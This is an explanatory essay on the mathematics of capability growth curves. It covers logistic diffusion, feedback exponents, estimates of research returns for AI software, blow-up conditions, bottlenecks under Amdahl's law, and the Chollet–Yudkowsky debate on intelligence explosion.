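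When Van den Bulte and Lilien left advertising out of the analysis, the doctors most exposed to colleagues who had adopted the drug had two to three times the odds of adopting it themselves, compared with doctors with no such exposure. This effect was statistically significant on all four measures of exposure. When they included advertising, it was significant on none of them, and a model with no imitation fitted about equally well. This is consistent with the doctors' own accounts, in which 57% named a sales representative as the original influence on them and 7% named a colleague.

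However, exposure to colleagues and Lederle's advertising rose together, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, so data like these cannot separate their effects precisely. The reanalysis removes the evidence that imitation drove the adoption of tetracycline, but it does not prove that the doctors did not influence one another.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI progress as driven by computing power. They assume that better algorithms come from computing power spent on experiments, not from the labour of people or AI systems, so better AI cannot speed up research. In the data from 2019 to 2025, both computing power and METR's time horizon grew exponentially. Under the model, this implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would halve that of the time horizon.

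They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. This slowdown appears as a bend on a logarithmic axis, but it is not the top of an S, because computing power and the time horizon are both still growing. Even if computing power stopped growing, algorithms would keep improving under the model's equation for research, at a growth rate that falls towards zero.

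### Telling the causes apart

An S-shaped curve does not reveal its cause. The size of a breeding herd and scores on a benchmark that measures steady progress can follow identical logistic curves, so even perfect data on herd size and scores could not distinguish the two processes. Distinguishing them requires a change in some other condition or a measurement of something else.

Young looks for evidence of feedback in the ratio of acceleration to speed, F″/F′. If people adopt a product once enough others have, and thresholds become more common as one moves up from the lowest, the ratio rises at first, because each new adopter adds to the pressure on a growing number of people. If a steadily moving outside force drives adoption instead, the ratio never rises for a normal distribution of thresholds, or for most other common distributions. An early rise is therefore evidence of feedback, provided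 that any outside force is steady. The absence of a rise doesn't show whether there was feedback, since the ratio falls throughout a logistic curve, whatever the cause. Young also notes that an outside force that can speed up and slow down can produce any rising curve.

Changing the level directly is a stronger test for feedback. Suppose a company gives its product to 5% of its potential customers. Sales to everyone else speed up if people imitate each other, but not if they are only waiting for the price to fall, in which case the company has just lost those customers. Similarly, leaking the answers to 20 questions can raise a benchmark score by up to 20 points, but it does not help the next AI system improve faster.

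A harder test shows whether the AI's ability is growing more slowly or only its benchmark score is. In the table above, yearly gains between years 6 and 9 shrink from 21 points to 1 on the original test but grow from 4 to 26 on the harder one. A system whose ability leveled off near 100 could have produced the same original scores on a test with one question at each of 100 levels, but it would keep scoring zero on questions above level 100.

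A new test is not always necessary. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question from many models' answers and drops every question that the three most capable models all answer correctly. It then measures capability from the remaining questions, holding their estimated difficulties fixed so that all models stay on the same scale.

Switching to a harder test can mislead in the opposite direction. Scores on a new benchmark start at the bottom of their own S-curve, so they accelerate even if ability does not. Ho and colleagues also suspect their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

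If ability itself has slowed down or sped up, either feedback or the inputs could be responsible. Holding the inputs fixed would separate their effects. A herd with a fixed supply of food and land still grows along a full S-curve, whereas sales that depend only on a falling price stop rising once the price stops falling. Nobody can hold the inputs to AI fixed, but statistical estimates can approximate the result. Ho and colleagues calculate that if the computation used to train models had stayed constant, better algorithms alone would still have raised capability by about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, though this estimate is rough, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5.

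Those 0.3 units do not measure feedback, because other inputs were still growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, all improvement in algorithms comes from the growing computing power spent on experiments. A full test would also hold that computing power and the number of human researchers fixed, and check whether progress still sped up as the AI systems helping those researchers improved.

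## When improvement that feeds on itself bends a curve upward

Feedback bends a capability curve upward when a higher level of capability makes further improvement faster. Suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on the level already reached:

A′ = f(A)

The level rises at speed f(A), and every point it rises changes the speed by f′(A), the slope of f. The acceleration is the product of the two:

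A″ = f(A) · f′(A)

While the level is rising, f(A) is positive, so acceleration has the same sign as f′(A). The curve bends upward if a higher level raises the speed, bends downward if it lowers the speed, and stays straight if it has no effect.

For example, a system at level 50 might improve by 5 points a year. If each extra point adds 0.1 points a year to that speed, the acceleration is 5 × 0.1, or 0.5 points per year per year. The formula for acceleration on a logistic curve is a special case of this calculation.

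Any positive feedback can bend the curve upward. Even a coding assistant that makes engineers slightly faster with each release can do this, provided that their work does not get harder at the same rate.

### Growth in outside inputs

A curve can also bend upward without any feedback. If the speed depends on some outside input I as well as on the level, the acceleration has two parts:

A″ = (change in speed per point of level) × A′ + (change in speed per unit of input) × I′

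Only the first part is feedback. The second is positive whenever a useful input is growing.

Suppose 100 researchers each add 0.1 points a year, however good the AI systems already are, and the team grows by 20% a year. The team adds 10 points in the first year, then 12, 14.4 and 17.3. The curve bends upward and soon looks exponential, but it would become a straight line as soon as hiring stopped.

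### The feedback exponent

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that economists typically describe the strength of feedback with a power of the level:

A′ = kA^r

Doubling the level multiplies the speed by 2^r. With g for the growth rate, as before, differentiation gives

A″ = r · (A′)²/A
g′ = (r − 1) · g²

Squares are positive, so the curve bends upward on an ordinary axis when r is above 0 and on a logarithmic axis when r is above 1.

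The table compares six systems that all start at level 100 with a speed of 10 points a year. The initial growth rate is 10%, and the initial acceleration happens to equal r.

| r | Speed at level 200 | Growth rate at level 200 | Years from 100 to 200 | Years from 200 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 2.5% | 15 | 60 |
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
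| 1.5 | 28.3 | 14.1% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 20% | 5 | 2.5 |

When r is below 0, progress slows further progress. At r = −1, the first doubling of the level halves the speed, and the next doubling takes 60 years. When r is 0, the level has no effect on the speed, so the curve is a straight line.

When r is between 0 and 1, a higher level raises the speed, but less than proportionally. At r = 0.5, the speed rises by half a point per year every year, so the level grows like the square of time. At r = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, so growth is exponential.

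When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fixed ratio, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. At r = 2 they take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, for a total of 10 years. In general, the level would reach infinity after 1/((r − 1)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With the same g₀, that is 20 years at r = 1.5 and 100 years at r = 1.1. The hyperbola 60/(6 − t) in the table of invented levels also has r = 2.

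### Two thresholds for "accelerating"

When r lies between 0 and 1, disputes about whether progress is "accelerating" can come down to the choice of axis. At r = 0.5, for example, the speed rises from 10 to 14.1 points a year while the growth rate falls from 10% to 7.1%. "Diminishing returns" is also ambiguous. It can mean that doubling the level less than doubles the speed (r below 1) or that it reduces the speed (r below 0).

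Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a toy model in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. The model starts with one system, and each system writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two systems. The next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Because the number of papers needed triples each time while the number of systems only doubles, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months.

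Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle" and describe progress as slowing down, which is true on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the curve bends upward. Efficiency rises from 1 to 2 in the first two months, from 2 to 4 in the next three, and from 4 to 8 in the last four and a half, so the average gain per month increases from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.89.

In their contrasting example, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Successive doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion, because only the software improves.

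Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also set the threshold at r = 1. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as a growth rate that rises with the level while all outside inputs stay fixed. By that definition, a system with r = 0.9 is not accelerating, although its speed rises 1.87-fold with every doubling. They add that people often confuse a feedback loop with an explosion, as Good did in 1965. If machines can design better machines, there is a feedback loop, but its strength depends on how quickly design gets harder.

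### A model of research

To estimate r for AI, economists start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's experiments and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by 41%.

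The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A shows its effect on the growth rate:

A′/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

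With L fixed, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so a constant number of human researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth of technologies with the growth of the research behind them. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

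The model changes if AI systems do the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work a unit of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while harder ideas divide it by 2^β. Growth is super-exponential if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1.

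Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that the number of human researchers doubles every year. In the long run, efficiency also doubles every year. If hiring stops, efficiency grows linearly, because r is 1 − β = 0. If AI systems take over the research instead, r is 1, and efficiency keeps growing exponentially without any new computers or people.

Eth and Davidson's toy model fits the same formula. It has no duplicated effort, so λ is 1. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, so 2^β is 3, which makes β about 1.58 and r about 0.42. In the explosion, 2^β is 1.5, which makes β about 0.58 and r about 1.42.

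The loop is weaker while people still do part of the research. If doubling AI efficiency multiplies total research effort by only 2^s, with s below 1, then r = 1 + sλ − β. Growth is super-exponential only if sλ/β is above 1. If λ/β is 1.5, for example, s has to exceed two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version of this condition and roughly estimate that the present loop is below the threshold.

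### What the model leaves out

The step L = CA treats doubling an AI system's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of systems. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He considers it a lower bound, since AI systems would presumably use their research time to make their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

Tadepalli also objects to this step. If only the total amount of labour matters, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher do not make up for work that none of them can do, and r = 1 + λ − β overstates the feedback.

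The model also has only one input that grows, which is labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that research also needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that slower growth in either could slow software progress.

### Estimates of λ/β

Researchers can estimate λ/β before AI takes over the research, using the period in which people did it. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β in the equation for the growth rate. So λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, and

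λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research labour)

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. It can mislead when λ is small. With more data, they fit the whole equation, including a term for random variation, and choose the values of λ and β that make the observed progress most likely. When data are scarce, they add prior assumptions about which values are plausible. Without such assumptions, they need efficiency levels from at least four dates.

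One of the researchers' cases is Stockfish, a frequently updated open-source chess program. The researchers measured how much less computation each version from 2013 to 2024 needed to reach the same playing strength. Efficiency jumped suddenly in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks, so the model of random variation has to allow for jumps. The researchers estimate that λ/β for chess is about 0.83, which would be a fizzle.

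The table below compares this estimate with others. The language-model figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The last column gives the feedback exponent, assuming effort is never duplicated (λ = 1).

| Type of software | λ/β | Range | Source | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues | 0.80 |
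| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli | 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill | 1.5 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues | 1.7 |

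Most of the central estimates are above 1, but five of the seven ranges include 1. For those five, the data are not enough to tell whether growth would be super-exponential.

The answer is clearer on an ordinary axis, where the model implies that efficiency would probably follow an upward-bending curve if AI did all the research, even in a fizzle. This is because λ is at most 1, so any λ/β above 0.5 makes r positive, and every central estimate is above 0.5. Eth and Davidson calculate that with λ/β at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each takes longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

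Tadepalli's estimate is the most recent, and it concerns the computation needed to run a model rather than train it, which matters most for how many AI researchers can be run. His main source is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, which he infers from the prices of freely downloadable models. He combines this with three estimates based on training and gets an efficiency growth rate of 92% a year. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies, his measure of research input, have grown at 86% a year. (Both are instantaneous rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth over a full year.) Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07.

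His range allows for growth that slows sharply or speeds up sharply. Suppose λ is 1 and AI systems take over all the research when efficiency is growing at 92% a year. A year later, the growth rate would be 43% at the bottom of the range, 98% at the central estimate and 207% at the top.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Efficiency growth is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates for AI training that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all kinds of software improvement combined. They use threefold and assume that research input also triples every year, so λ/β equals 1. With the same growth in research input, 1.5-fold efficiency growth would give a λ/β of 0.37, and tenfold growth would give 2.1. Tadepalli calculates that, in his model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether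 a software-driven explosion would occur, more than all his other inputs combined.

Research input is no easier to measure. For chess, Erdil and colleagues could count the people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, a narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller number. Faster input growth lowers the estimate of λ/β. Erdil and colleagues often can't tell from the data which count is right, because no measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

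Computing power is a further problem because it grew along with the number of researchers. If bigger experiments caused much of the progress, estimates that credit it all to people are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson raise the measured values of λ/β by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's initial training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives their best guess of about 1 to 4, which they then cut to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. With λ at 1, that range runs from a straight line (r = 0) to an explosion (r = 1.5).

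These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson argue that better software also makes experiments cheaper, so researchers could run more of them on the same computers, but they regard the question as open. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the existing data are too weak and the models too crude to settle it, and call for targeted experiments.

### Super-exponential growth that stays finite

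In the equation A′ = kA^r, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. For any positive f, the time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite (Ord's blow-up condition), the level reaches infinity at a finite date. Super-exponential growth requires only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rises above every fixed value.

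The function f(A) = A log A meets the requirement for super-exponential growth but not the blow-up condition. Its growth rate, log A, increases without limit, but so slowly that the integral of 1/f(A) is infinite. The logarithm of the level grows exponentially. If that logarithm doubles every year, a level that starts at 10 is 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years the level has more than a thousand digits, but it is finite then and at every later date.

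Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another's work, so that each one's contribution was proportional to the logarithm of A. Ord considers this plausible, but he says such functions occupy a narrow zone in this kind of model, since a little duplicated effort or a slight increase in difficulty could push growth out of it. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes growth singular. The zone is much wider when improvement comes in separate rounds, since singular growth then also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

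A rising growth rate therefore doesn't indicate an approaching singularity. If the rate rises by a fixed amount each month, from 10% to 20% to 30% in Ord's example, the level grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is slower than growth under A log A.

### Why measured returns cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out that growth will explode. A range where f is weak can be followed by one where it is much stronger, or vice versa.

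Such measurements may not reveal whether the level A would reach infinity at a finite date. It would if the speed of improvement followed A^1.07 but not if it followed A log A, and the two functions can be hard to tell apart. For any f, the local feedback exponent is the percentage by which the speed rises when the level rises by 1%. For A log A it equals 1 + 1/ln A, which is about 1.07 when A is one million. If the number of AI researchers grew from one million to ten million, the measured speed would increase about 11.7-fold under either function, with a difference of less than 1% between the two.

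For forecasts of the next few years, the distinction matters less than the size of the local exponent, because both functions give nearly the same growth over that range. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how the exponent changes as capability rises.

There are good reasons to expect λ/β to change. Eth and Davidson think it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of fixed hardware, although the first AI systems able to automate research may be far below those limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress.

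## Systems made of many parts: adding, multiplying and bottlenecks

The equations so far treat capability as a single quantity, but AI progress comes from many parts, including chips, training data, algorithms and researchers' work. These improve at different times and speeds. The shape of the overall capability curve depends on whether their gains add, multiply or are limited by whichever part lags behind.

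### Gains that add

Suppose each new technique eventually adds 10 points to a system's score. Its contribution follows a logistic curve that takes 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of the full amount, and each year another technique reaches the midpoint of its curve. Every technique levels off, but the total keeps rising at a rate that stays within about 0.2% of 10 points a year. This is because newer techniques speed up by almost exactly as much as older ones slow down.

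If each technique's gains come four times as fast and the spacing between techniques stays the same, the total rises in steps. Its growth rate varies between about 3 and 20 points a year, and it has two inflection points every year, none of which marks a lasting slowdown.

In the long run, the size and timing of the contributions matter more than the shape of their curves. If a new technique arrives each year and adds twice as much as the one before, the total doubles every year, because a year later every technique has a successor of the same age and twice the size. If each adds half as much as the one before (10 points, then 5, then 2.5), the total can never exceed 20. The individual curves are equally S-shaped in both cases, so the saturation of one technique reveals little about how the total will grow.

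Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Each generation added a step to the record, although a jet does not literally add its speed to a propeller plane's. The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor, so no new S-curve followed and the record levelled off.

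*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, 2005) tested whether single technologies follow an S-curve. It tracked 14 technologies in four industries and found that performance tended to move in steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp gains. A flat period is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling.

### Gains that multiply

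When parts multiply, their growth rates add. If A = B × C, then

A′/A = B′/B + C′/C

Effective compute, for example, is the product of spending, computing power per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, down from about elevenfold.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) apply the same idea to capability itself in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, and also fit it to METR's time horizons. They treat capability as the product of what a base language model can do and what it gains from reasoning training, which teaches it to work through a problem step by step before answering. They argue that the two multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model and substantially increases what that model can do.

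Their theorem covers any number of parts, n. Each follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and the midpoints come at equal intervals of α, which must be at least 2:

A = σ(t − α) · σ(t − 2α) · … · σ(t − nα)

Ge and colleagues prove that up to time 0, the product stays within a factor of five of an exponential with growth rate n. After the last midpoint, it lies between a quarter of the ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it roughly follows

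A ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (n − t/α)²)

They call this middle stretch "squared exponential growth", though it is slower than exponential. The squared term in the exponent is negative, so the formula describes the rising side of a bell curve, and its growth rate, n − t/α, falls steadily.

The exact growth rate is easier to interpret than the theorem's bounds. The growth rate of a logistic curve is proportional to the unused share of its ceiling, so here

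A′/A = [1 − σ(t − α)] + … + [1 − σ(t − nα)]

Each part contributes almost 1 while it is far below its midpoint and almost nothing once it has saturated. The table shows three parts with midpoints at times 4, 8 and 12.

| Time | Growth rate | Level (% of ceiling) | Speed (points per unit of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
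| 12 | 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 88 | 11 |

The curve flattens throughout on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis it bends upward until time 12, when the last part passes its midpoint. By then the growth rate is less than a fifth of its initial value.

In this model, continued exponential growth requires new parts to replace those that saturate. That conclusion follows partly from the set-up, because all the parts grow at full rate from the start and the growth rate can only fall. The equation that Ge and colleagues fit to data instead multiplies the base model's capability by 1 plus a reasoning term, which is zero for models without reasoning. A new part of this kind can raise the growth rate.

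Suppose a new technique eventually multiplies capability by ten. Its multiplier is 1 plus a term that rises to 9 along a logistic curve, with an early growth rate of 1 per year. At first, the technique adds almost nothing to the growth rate of overall capability. Its contribution peaks at 52 percentage points a year, when it has raised capability 3.2-fold, and then fades. If such a technique arrived every five years, capability would grow tenfold every five years on average. On a logarithmic axis, this is the same as the additive case, with equal steps at equal intervals.

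The theorem therefore supports the forecast that exponential growth ends if breakthroughs stop. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. They also say validating the assumption that parts multiply will take much more work.

### When every part is necessary

Suppose an experiment takes ten days of work, nine for coding and one for deciding what to test. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the experiment takes 5.5 days, so the lab completes 1.8 times as many experiments. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the lab completes 5.3 times as many. Even if coding took no time, deciding what to test would still take a day, so the lab could complete at most ten times as many.

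This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes m times as fast, then

gain = 1/((1 − p) + p/m)

Steady progress in one part can therefore produce an S-curve in the whole. If coding speed keeps doubling every year, the lab's output rises from 1 to 1.8, 3.1, 4.7, 6.4, 7.8 and 8.8 times its original level over six years. This is exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10. Acceleration peaks after 1.3 years, and the inflection point comes after 3.2 years, when coding and deciding each take one day.

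The limit is less strict if plenty of one part can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. At ε = 0, the parts are needed in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. At ε = 1 or above, no part is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens to output if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share p of costs, while all other tasks stay as they are:

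gain = (1/(1 − p))^(ε/(1 − ε)), for ε below 1

At ε = 1/2, the exponent is 1 and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law. The table shows output after such automation as a multiple of output before it.

| Tasks automated | Share of costs | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine tenths of all tasks | 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

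Jones and Tonetti mostly use ε = 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all the economy's cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But this assumes that the people and machines that automation replaces stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − ε), and output would rise by almost four fifths.

### Parts that depend on one another

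Links between parts can also slow progress. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component can affect the cost of others. If the component is moving boxes across a room, for example, a conveyor belt that replaces a forklift may get in the way of other machines.

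Each attempt at innovation picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for the components that depend on it, d components in all. The new costs replace the old ones only if the group's total cost falls. In the simplest case, halving a group's cost makes the next success half as likely if d is 1 and an eighth as likely if d is 3, because all three new costs have to be low together.

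McNerney and colleagues show that, after many attempts, cost falls as

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if d is 1 and eight times as many if d is 3. The total number of components does not affect the exponent. In many real technologies, cost falls by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles, which corresponds to a γd of about 3.

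The model offers one explanation of why ideas get harder to find. If capability A is the inverse of cost and the number of attempts per year is constant, the model implies

A′ = kA^(1 − γd)

so γd plays the role of β in the research equation. If AI systems made the attempts themselves, in proportion to their level, the feedback exponent would be 2 − γd. With γ = 0.5, growth would be super-exponential for unlinked components (r = 1.5), exponential for groups of two (r = 1) and slower than exponential for groups of three (r = 0.5). On these assumptions, a more modular design, in which engineers can change one component without affecting others, could turn a fizzle into an explosion.

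When some components have more links than others, bottlenecks appear. Each component improves mainly through the easiest change that affects it, and in the long run the slowest-improving component determines how fast the whole improves. In one of the simulated designs, the slowest component improves only when a change to a group of four succeeds, while the next slowest needs only a group of two. The slowest component comes to dominate the total cost, which stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. In another design, four components improve equally slowly, and their separate cost drops average out to a fairly steady decline in the total.

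These results show that a whole technology can stall and then improve suddenly even when effort stays constant. They come from mathematics and simulation, so they do not establish that real technologies improve by random trial and error.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that bottlenecks prevent runaway growth in self-improving systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

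Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. He concludes that improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzee intelligence depends on these things too, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He agrees that a mind needs some experience to learn from, but not that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Go is a favourable example, though, because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

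Chollet also argues that a single AI could not build a better one, because building an AI takes a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky answers that single systems have already overtaken civilisation at chess and Go. He adds that human minds combine poorly, citing the chess champion Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. In the research model, this means that λ is low for people. It could be higher for AI systems, which can exchange information much faster.

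The premise most closely related to Amdahl's law is that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have the same computers. He guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold instead of 1,000-fold, but he is certain it would speed up. Under Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain would require thinking to take up 98% of research time. His guess is easier to defend if thinking can replace some computing, and he expects the faster researchers to run smaller experiments.

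Chollet's central premise is that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces arise. He repeats the point about bottlenecks in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, but accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. Yudkowsky responds that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some input ran short. In economic terms, the agents find substitutes. This shows that bottlenecks can be temporary, but not how long they last.

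Chollet argues that communication also slows progress. He says a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and scientists need more and more training as knowledge accumulates. Yudkowsky objects that the argument about brains would also rule out humans being much smarter than chimpanzees. He says training is a problem for people because each child has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy what it has learned.

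Finally, Chollet claims that science, the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, has progressed only linearly. For example, he says physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracies. He also points out that world economic output has grown exponentially.

Neither trend shows the effect of feedback alone, because economic output grew along with population, and scientific progress depends on how many people work on it. If scientific progress was linear while the number of scientists grew, new ideas must have become harder to find, offsetting the extra effort. That would weaken a feedback loop, but judgements about the importance of discoveries are too subjective to measure by how much.

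Chollet's conclusion holds if some necessary part improves slowly and nobody finds a substitute. His premises make this plausible but do not show that it must happen. Yudkowsky says he is only assessing Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an explosion. Settling the question would require measuring how strongly the parts limit one another.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti try to measure this for the United States economy. They call tasks that limit total output "weak links", and ask how much productivity growth came from machines taking over more of them. In their model, better machines helped mostly because businesses used them for more tasks. If businesses in the model automate no further tasks after 1950 but machines keep improving, at least 87% of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 does not happen.

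The exact figure is uncertain, and it falls to 57% if ε is 0.1 instead of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the history of which tasks were automated, a method they call "heroic". In their baseline, machines improved by 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at the same tasks. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that advantage shrinks to 0.1 points.

They then simulate a future in which automation speeds up both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If every machine instead improves as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

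What happens in the long run depends on the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in both scenarios. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them. Between these cases, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth then explodes if

(λ/β) · (θ_people + (s/(1 − s)) · θ_machines) > 1

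Each θ is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises productivity at given tasks, one for people and one for machines, and s is capital's share of income. The fraction s/(1 − s) reflects both the share of tasks that machines do and the extra machines that higher output pays for. The left side is 0.95 in the private-business scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario.

Raising λ/β from 0.33 to 0.35 would push the first scenario over the threshold, but this would hardly change the next few decades, because acceleration is very slow near the threshold. Even in the computer scenario, the explosion takes about 40 years, whereas a single equation with the same strength of feedback and no weak links would reach infinity in 23 years.

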